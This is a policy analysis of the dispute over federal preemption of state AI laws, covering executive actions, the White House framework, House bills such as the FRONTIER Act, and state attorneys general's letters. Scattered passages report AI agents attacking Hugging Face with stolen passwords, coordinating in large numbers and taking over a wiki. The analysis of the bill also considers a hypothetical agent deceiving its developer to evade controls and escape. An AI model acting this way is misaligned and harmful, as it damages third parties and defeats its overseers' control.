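States on the list were supposed to lose broadband money. In 2021 Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme to bring internet connections to places without them. The Trump administration told states to prefer the cheapest technology, which left about $21 billion unspent. Under the order, a state with an onerous AI law could not receive any of the money available for other purposes, such as teaching people to use the internet. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had an AI law might then have to promise not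 to enforce it during the grant.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was supposed to announce the broadband condition in March. At a House hearing on 30 June, its head, Arielle Roth, said there was still "no final decision" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). She promised guidance on the remaining money that summer. In September the agency opened a new round of construction funding for places that earlier rounds had missed, but it put off the guidance on other uses (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day it confirmed that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of the month six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were pressing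 for it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The construction round has gone ahead. In November, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reported that states had received lists of places that might qualify and would have about three months to settle challenges to them. There is no sign that any state has lost broadband money because of its AI laws. The money for other uses has been late for every state, including those that have passed no AI laws.

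The administration has put conditions on broadband money in other disputes. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that California accepted its funding in November but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone. A state could try the same approach with its AI laws.

If the administration withholds money, states will have several arguments in court. At the June hearing, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, pointed out that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add a condition only if a statute allows it. The administration answers that Congress gave NTIA some discretion over the leftover money. Trump ordered the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law",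 which protects the order from challenge but may mean that NTIA cannot impose the condition at all.

The Supreme Court also requires Congress to state conditions clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to. States joined BEAD years before anyone mentioned their AI laws. The administration could reply that states have no right to leftover money that NTIA hasn't yet awarded, and can decline it. This reply is reasonable if the statute lets NTIA withhold the money for its own reasons, which is disputed.

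A condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because young people were driving across state lines to drink. Trump anticipated this problem and told the department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband networks and the AI applications that rely on them. Roth told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". The link is fairly weak, because a family in rural Nebraska needs the same cable whether or not the state regulates hiring software.

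States would probably do worse arguing that the condition coerces them. In 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The unspent broadband money averages about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the programme, a small part of most state budgets.

### The two commissions

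Trump also gave tasks to two federal commissions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and broadcast services, was to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would give companies the single reporting rule that the governors also seem to want, though the governors' standing policy would let states keep stricter rules. The FCC's 90-day deadline for starting the proceeding runs from the day the Commerce Department publishes its list. The commission's chair, Brendan Carr, has said it will start the proceeding and is "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reports.

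The FCC's authority to override state AI laws is doubtful. A Congressional Research Service report, cited in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), concluded that the FCC can override state law only for services it regulates. Congress has not told it to regulate AI models. Six days after the order, 22 states and the District of Columbia made a similar objection to an earlier FCC inquiry into state AI laws, in a filing from the California Attorney General (2025). Republican-led Utah and Tennessee were among them. The administration can reply that it has asked the FCC only to consider a standard, but the FCC would still need authority to impose one.

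The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Trump asked it to explain when this power overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. It voted 2–0 to publish a proposed statement, four months late, and invited comments until 31 July. Under the proposal, the FTC would treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steered a model's answers toward an ideological goal. A state law that required such deception would conflict with federal law and so be invalid.

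For example, a lender in Denver might use a model to predict which applicants are most likely to repay a loan. The developer, worried about Colorado's law, has adjusted the model to recommend more applicants from groups that it would otherwise reject more often. The lender thinks it is getting the model's best prediction. In the FTC's view, the developer has deceived the lender, and wanting to comply with Colorado's law is no excuse. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission is concerned with deliberate steering, and that false answers caused by the technology's limits would not by themselves break the law.

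The developer could obey both laws by telling the lender about the adjustment, which would leave no conflict for federal law to resolve. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect states to argue this. They suggest the FTC would likely reply that state laws can obstruct the purpose of federal law by pushing companies into adjustments that are hard to disclose fully. The commission wants disclosures to be prominent and lasting, so a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough, but if a clear notice would work, it would remove most of the conflict.

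The theory also assumes that a model has a truthful output for the state to distort. That makes sense if someone asks when a war ended, but less so for a ranking of job applicants, which depends on what the employer values and on whose past decisions the developer used as training data. Two honest developers could produce different rankings.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement. It argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate, and that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading claims about products, which the First Amendment does not protect. Courts would decide whether a state law conflicts with the statute, and they would not have to accept the FTC's interpretation.

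### The March 2026 framework

The order also required White House officials to write a proposal for Congress, which they published on 20 March 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted Congress to pass it "this year", according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. Congress had not passed it by the midterm elections.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a few pages long and covers seven areas: children, communities, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, workers, and the preemption of state laws. To protect children, Congress would require age checks and measures to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI services that minors are likely to use. For communities, Congress would protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres and make it easier for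 developers to get federal permits. It would also strengthen enforcement against AI scams and make sure that national security agencies understand what frontier models can do.

The White House thinks the law allows developers to train models on copyrighted works, but it would leave that question to the courts. It would have Congress consider protecting people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or appearance. To protect free speech, it would stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for ideological reasons. EFF would presumably like the FTC to follow the same principle. To encourage innovation, the White House would let companies test products under relaxed rules and make federal data easier to use for training. It would also add AI to worker training programmes without new regulation.

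On preemption, the White House wants Congress to stop states from doing three things:

- regulating the development of AI
- unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it
- penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could still decide where companies build data centres, and could set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as schools and policing.

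The framework's protection for state child-safety laws is narrower than the December order's. In the order, Trump told his officials not to propose overriding lawful state AI laws on child safety. In the framework, they asked Congress to spare "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for chatbots that act as companions for teenagers clearly fits the order's exception but may not fit the framework's. The White House could answer that its own proposals would protect those teenagers in every state.

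Reactions to the federal framework mostly depended on whether people saw state rules as a burden or a safeguard. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation praised its focus on spreading AI widely, while Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it a way to protect big technology companies, according to Government Technology's *What the New Federal AI Framework Could Mean for States*. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the governors' association was more concerned about centralising regulation and stressed local governments' role in dealing with early risks.

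### Where the White House and the governors disagree

The White House and the governors disagree about how the federal government should use its authority over AI development. The governors want independent safety reviews and incident reports. The White House opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules, and prefers existing regulators and standards set by industry. Its framework would have security agencies consult developers about dangerous capabilities, but would not require anyone to test a model before release. If Congress adopted the framework as written, states could not regulate development and the federal government would regulate it very little. The White House argues that heavy federal rules would hold companies back just as state rules do.

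The White House and the governors also disagree about state rules on the use of AI. Suppose Indiana required a doctor to review every insurance claim that a model recommends denying. A clerk may lawfully deny a claim without AI and might not need a doctor's approval, so the White House could say the rule unduly burdens AI. The governors would let Indiana decide. The White House would argue that a bad denial is equally bad whether a clerk or a model makes it, so the state should write one rule for both. Indiana might answer that a model can deny 10,000 claims in an afternoon, and that a mistake in it affects far more people than one careless clerk could. Much would depend on how courts interpreted "unduly", which the White House has not defined.

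The disagreement over liability may be harder to settle. If a swindler used a voice model to impersonate people's grandchildren and ask for money, the framework would let a state prosecute the swindler but not penalise the developer for the fraud, even if the developer had ignored months of complaints about similar calls. The White House worries that developers cannot supervise millions of users and would restrict their models for everyone if they risked being penalised for every crime. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for crimes they couldn't have foreseen, but it is weaker when the developer knew about the problem and could have fixed it cheaply.

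The governors' standing policy discourages preemption of tort law, the law on compensation for harm, so states following it would want to keep that choice. It is also unclear whether "penalise" covers only fines or also lawsuits by victims. If it covers lawsuits, someone who lost her savings might be able to sue only a swindler nobody can find.

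## What Congress has proposed, and how close it comes to the governors' split

Congress has moved closer to the governors since 2025, when Republican leaders tried to suspend most state AI laws without writing federal rules to replace them. In 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed two measures that would regulate AI developers federally and override some or all state rules on AI development, but leave most state rules on its use in place. Neither has passed.

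### The failed bans of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, apart from generally applicable laws. The ban would have covered the use of AI as well as its development. A state that required employers to tell applicants when software had scored them would probably have had to stop enforcing that rule until 2035.

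Senate rules keep provisions that have little to do with money out of budget reconciliation bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband funding. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) that he was holding $42 billion "hostage" and making states choose between broadband and consumer protection. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but soon abandoned it because she thought it left children and performers exposed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

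The ban was hard to defend because it took away state protections without replacing them. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who has led the House's work on preemption, said in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) that people had misunderstood it, and that the federal government still needed to "go first". His defence that the ban was never a long-term solution would be more convincing if it had been for one year instead of ten.

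Republicans tried again that November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and that their leaders hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But the bill needs votes from both parties, and Democrats had little reason to give up state laws without strong federal ones. Negotiators dropped the language in December. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) concludes that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise.

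### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to work with. LawAI reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they and four colleagues, two from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

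The safety rules would apply to developers of frontier models, and the most demanding would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that most companies that merely use AI would have no new safety duties.

A large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the plan must cover risk assessments, protection of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it), and decisions about using a model inside the company as well as selling it. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

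The developer would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is adequate. Suppose a developer promises to ask each new model 20 questions about nerve agents before release. If the developer asks all 20, it has followed its plan, even if the questions are too easy to reveal anything. An auditor who also judges the plan can object to the questions.

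Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put people at imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and audits, and could sue to enforce the rules alongside the federal government. Fines would reach $1 million a day. A company that punished an employee for reporting a violation of federal AI law would have to reinstate the employee with double back pay.

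In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The savings clause protects generally applicable laws, laws on the use or deployment of AI, and common-law remedies such as lawsuits over defective products.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists some of the state laws affected. California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data, or enforce part of its law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would also "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, meaning it would make their main requirements national. Roll Call notes that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.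 Either way, the state could no longer enforce or tighten its own version.

The preemption would end after three years, but the federal duties on developers would apparently continue. States could then pass new development rules on top of them. They could probably also resume enforcing their old ones without another vote, because preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it. Congress could extend the preemption before it ran out. Trahan's office presents the deadline as a way to keep Congress working on AI, and the deadline does give companies that like the preemption a reason to come back and negotiate. It would also leave a developer planning a model for 2030 unsure which rules would apply.

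### Objections to the draft

The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates objected too. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also opposed it.

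Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to press Trahan. The sponsors answer that the draft would spread the best state rules to the whole country and have state attorneys general enforce them, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

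The draft would benefit people in states with no frontier AI law, who would gain protections they lack. It would do less for New York, where developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours under state law but would usually have 15 days under the draft. State attorneys general could not help much, because they could enforce only the federal deadline.

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. He said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. The sponsors can reply that most such laws would survive because they regulate how companies deploy AI. A state law on how developers must train a chatbot to respond to a suicidal teenager would be less likely to survive, because it regulates how they build the model.

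The draft's provisions for workers are mostly about collecting information. An employer announcing mass layoffs would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations and study possible help for displaced workers. The draft offers little to unions that want a say over whether employers adopt AI software.

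The sponsors had said they wanted comments before introducing a bill. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the draft could get through committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. It develops the part of the June draft that deals with catastrophic risk and leaves out the workforce and research programmes. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

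- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a risk plan and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the department.
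- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed verification organisation must assess it at least every six months.

The spending test corrects a weakness in the June draft. A laboratory that spends $2 billion on models and sells $100 million of services would have been exempt from the draft's main duties, but it counts as large under the bill. A laboratory that spends $20 billion and sells nothing would still be exempt, because a developer must meet both tests. It could have the world's most capable model, use it only internally, and never publish a risk plan.

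The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its plan. Only the very large developers need someone to judge whether the plan is adequate, and the bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard may be hard to apply, because an auditor would have to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance that the same model helps someone start an epidemic. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that would make a less useful one fail.

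The House sponsors would leave these assessments to private organisations that the developer hires, with several rules meant to stop them going easy on a client. An organisation needs a government licence and must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. It can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. However, victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the bill relies mainly on licensing to keep assessors strict.

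All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline as New York's. The 24-hour rule remains for imminent danger to life, but those reports go to a law enforcement agency. Incidents include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and "loss of control". The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. If an agent tried to escape and failed, the developer would have to report it if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

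The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the governors have not asked for. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Wilful violations could lead to prison. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, so the section also protects developers from improvised orders.

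### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

The bill's preemption clause has no expiry date, but it covers less than the one in the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reporting of safety incidents. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own agencies' AI.

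California could probably keep requiring summaries of training data, since its law isn't about catastrophic risk. States could protect employees who report dangers at AI companies, which the bill does not do. A state might even be able to ban the release of any model that failed its developer's own safety tests, because such a ban requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report. A developer could still argue, perhaps successfully, that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme.

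The meaning of "new" in the clause is unclear. It could exempt existing state laws, but Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, and the clause forbids states to "enforce" such obligations as well as adopt them. "New" could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could copy the federal rules into its own law. The sponsors should clarify this before the bill passes.

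The bill would block more state rules on incident reporting than it replaces. The federal duty to report incidents covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model". If thieves stole a biology model that a start-up had trained with a hundredth of that computation, federal law would not require a report, and a state could not pass an AI law requiring one unless a court limited the ban to frontier models. The Commerce Department could not close this gap by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows the department only to raise it. The gap would probably grow as better training methods let developers get more capability from the same computation.

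The timing is also awkward. Preemption would begin on enactment because the bill sets no later date, but the department would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system, and large developers would have at least a year before they needed a published plan or an audit. If the bill does displace existing state laws, a company in California could spend months under neither set of rules. Congress could easily fix this by delaying each part of the preemption until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

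### Proposals in the Senate

Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Several senators would handle preemption differently from the House sponsors.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, without requiring states to give up their laws in return. That would suit the governors, but it offers companies nothing in exchange for their support.

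Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act the same month, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that get in the way of a product. A waiver would not exempt a company from state law, which may be why Cruz has pursued preemption separately.

The plan Blackburn outlined in December 2025 comes closer to trading preemption for new federal rules. It would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it would also require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would add federal protections for children and performers. She helped defeat the 2025 ban, apparently less because she opposed preemption itself than because the ban offered so little in return.

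### Prospects in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, as IAPP's *A View from DC* notes, so they cannot schedule a vote. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, they will have to introduce it again.

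*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats are set to control both chambers after that. Supporters of preemption could still try to attach a deal to a year-end bill, but Democrats can expect better terms if they wait a month. Even then, they cannot write the law alone, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance and Trump can veto whatever passes. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but says the process might not be quick.

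On 19 November, three days before the governors published their principles, Trahan released a new summary of the bill calling for "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In the three areas the bill covers, this change would replace its maximum standard with a minimum that states could exceed.

### The proposals compared

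The table shows the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July, without the change Trahan now wants.

| | November principles | White House framework | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Development rules** | Washington handles national risks; unclear whether states keep stricter rules | States may not regulate development | States may not enforce laws specifically on model development | States may not add developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
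| **Use rules** | States decide in fields they already regulate | States may not unduly burden otherwise lawful activities | States keep them | States keep them if they add no duties on developers about building or releasing models |
| **Audits** | Independent safety reviews of advanced models | None required | Licensed auditor for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Annual audit for large developers; assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
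| **Incident reports** | Required for serious incidents and breaches | None required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| **Duration of preemption** | No period proposed | No end date | Three years | No end date |

The governors are closer to the House sponsors than to the White House on most of these points. The governors and the sponsors both want independent reviews and incident reports, and both would leave states to decide how hospitals, employers and insurers may use AI. Indiana, for example, could require a doctor to review claims that a model recommends denying, without having to show that the rule was not an undue burden. The House sponsors would also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, one of the conditions in the governors' *Principles of Federalism*. The June draft would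 preserve product liability claims against developers, while the White House would protect developers from penalties for what other people do with their models.

Some state rules on use could still conflict with the FRONTIER Act. If Utah required hospitals to buy only models whose developers had disclosed how they test for dangerous capabilities, the rule would apply to hospitals, but developers would have to disclose their testing or lose those customers. A court would have to decide whether that counts as an obligation on developers.

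The main dispute is over whether states may regulate AI development more strictly than Congress does. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, said the sponsors wanted a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. A federal floor would not create a uniform standard, so Trahan's new position fits the governors' standing policy better than it fits the bill's original purpose. Obernolte and the White House would have to decide whether a floor is still worth passing.

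With a federal floor, someone also has to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require reports within 24 hours, faster than the federal rule, but only for incidents that injure someone, so it would cover fewer incidents. The state law might be preempted if courts compared the two laws as a whole. If they compared one requirement at a time, the shorter deadline could stay in force alongside the broader federal duty, and companies would have to follow both. Congress could avoid some of this uncertainty by stating in the bill that a state may shorten a deadline or add to the list of incidents.

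Trahan's proposal also gives the governors a chance to say whether they would give up stricter state laws on frontier models. They could refuse by endorsing a federal floor or agree by accepting the July text.

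## The case for letting states regulate AI development as well

The governors have not made clear whether states would give up their own rules on AI development. But in September 2026, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate frontier models while leaving state AI laws in force, so that a developer could answer to both levels of government.

### The attorneys general's letters

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, and voters in most states elect theirs separately from the governor. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to attach a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill. On 25 November, the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter in which 36 of its members opposed the ban. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Cohen Seglias counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents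 among them.

Letitia James of New York and her counterparts in North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire led dozens of state attorneys general in a letter urging Congress not to block state AI laws, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). James wanted every state to be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations". The signatories argued more narrowly that blocking state laws when Congress had set no national standards risked "disastrous consequences for our communities". Congress could meet that objection by setting the standards first.

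The state laws they defended were mostly use rules, such as bans on sexual deepfakes, on deceiving voters and on using algorithms to set rents. A governor who supports the November principles could have signed the letter without contradiction. The California Attorney General went further in his own letter, defending California's new reporting requirements for frontier models, which are development rules, as a guard against "AI-induced catastrophic harms".

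The September 2026 letter is mostly about AI development. Signatories from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa sent it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. (ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) lists all 24 states, despite the number in its headline.) The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) sets out their demands. Federal experts would oversee safety testing, and the government would lead the response to incidents and publish its findings. People free of pressure to maximise profit would make critical safety decisions. The United States would work with other countries to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning dangerous AI far more capable than people. Congress would also not override state laws, and would let state officials enforce the federal ones.

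The attorneys general accept a large federal role in frontier safety. They wrote that they were already trying to hold developers accountable under state law, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters". States also need a federal role because they cannot negotiate an AI agreement with China themselves.

They also argued that developers have too little incentive to act quickly or be candid. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI first blamed the attack on a few agents, before outside researchers found that more than 1,200 had been working together. They added that OpenAI disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after journalists reported it. This is a good argument for making companies report incidents to someone, but a federal agency could receive the reports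 just as well as a state could.

Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only Republican to sign in September. None of the 11 Republicans who had signed in November 2025 joined him. They may have disliked a large federal programme, or been reluctant to criticise a president of their own party. Republican attorneys general were still interested in AI, though. In August, 15 of them, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, and an order to halt a test is more intrusive than most development rules.

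The governors of Maryland, North Carolina, Indiana and Utah lead the council that wrote the November principles. The attorneys general of all four states signed the first letter, but only those of Maryland and North Carolina signed the second. If Governors Moore of Maryland and Stein of North Carolina offered to give up state rules on development, they would contradict their own states' attorneys general.

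Some of the September signatories might still accept federal preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. Phil Weiser of Colorado, who did not sign in November, wrote to Congress that preemption would be appropriate if the federal framework were "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. Colorado nevertheless joined the September letter, which rules out preemption altogether. The two positions are compatible if Weiser thinks no current federal proposal is strong enough.

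Others sound less flexible. Dan Rayfield of Oregon wants federal safety standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*). Keith Ellison of Minnesota said that the government regulates aircraft and aspirin and should regulate AI too (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*). These examples are awkward for an opponent of preemption, because federal law overrides much state law on aviation and drugs.

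### Legislatures, cities and technology officers

On 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump signed his order on state AI laws, five organisations asked him to reconsider it. NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* (2025) came from the National Conference of State Legislatures and the Council of State Governments, which represent state officials; the National League of Cities and the US Conference of Mayors, which represent cities; and NASCIO itself, which represents the officials who run state governments' technology. They objected that the order ignored years of bipartisan work, left states unsure of their federal funding and could lead to expensive lawsuits. They proposed an "Intergovernmental AI Working Group" in which state and local officials could help shape national policy.

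The five organisations wanted a "strong, unified framework", so they were not against national rules, but they did not specify who should regulate AI development. NASCIO was more specific in another statement, calling for a "federal baseline" that would not erode state protections. Its executive director, Doug Robinson, said in January 2026 that he would prefer a collaborative model, "perhaps with a federal floor" that states could build on, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders*.

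The National Governors Association did not sign the joint statement, and it does not appear to have explained why. Its members had disagreed about preemption earlier that year. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* recounts that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, backed a federal moratorium although he had signed his state's AI law. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. One of them, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, was chairing the association when the joint statement came out, so the association probably did not decline to sign because its leaders favoured preemption. Perhaps it could not reach a consensus, although the state legislatures' organisation also represents both parties and did sign. Three months after the statement, the association summarised the White House's framework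 for its members without taking a position on it.

### How a federal floor would work

The governors would divide oversight by subject. If reporting a stolen model counts as part of developing AI, the federal government would write the reporting rule, and Indiana would still decide how insurers may use the model. Under a federal floor, Congress would also write a reporting rule, but any state could add a stricter one, so two governments could regulate the same developer on the same matter.

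Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, as the House sponsors' June 2026 draft would, and New York gave them three, as its law will from 1 January 2027. On Monday 1 March, a Texas developer that sells its models in New York discovers that thieves have copied the weights of its newest model.

- **Under a federal floor**, the developer must report to New York by Thursday 4 March and to Washington by Tuesday 16 March. It could send both the same report on the Thursday.
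- **Under a federal ceiling**, New York cannot enforce its shorter deadline, and the developer can wait until 16 March.
- **Under a split by subject**, reporting belongs to Washington, so the developer can again wait until 16 March.

If New York had given the developer 30 days to report instead of three, its law would make no practical difference under a floor, because the developer would still have to report to the federal government by 16 March.

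The extra 12 days could be valuable. OpenAI's agents used stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face, and people can change their passwords only once they know they were stolen. But after three days a developer may not know who stole its model or how, and a hurried guess could mislead officials. New York could ask for a short notice within three days and a fuller account later.

Neither deadline helps until the developer knows it has something to report. The Republican attorneys general wrote in August that Hugging Face had detected the attack and called the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If the three days start when a developer discovers an incident, it has no duty to report before then.

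Congress would have to say clearly that states may shorten the federal deadline. Otherwise a court might rule that New York's shorter deadline defeats the purpose of giving developers 15 days to investigate.

The attorneys general also want to enforce the federal deadline themselves. If a developer filed no report by 16 March and the federal agency did nothing, Ohio could sue the developer even without a reporting law of its own. This power may matter more to most states than the freedom to write stricter rules, because they have no law on frontier models to protect.

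### Acting sooner

States have moved faster than Congress. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), they were regulating AI more and more six months after Trump's order. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, while Congress has enacted none. But states can also be slow; New York's deadline, for example, was not yet in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

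The states' speed is a good reason not to block their laws while Congress does nothing, but a weaker reason to keep those laws once Congress has passed a strong one. At that point, a better argument is that states can correct a rule more easily than Congress can. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas most state legislatures meet every year and can usually amend a law by a simple majority. In the November 2025 letter, the attorneys general argued that new technologies need a rapid response from the states, as Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* explains.

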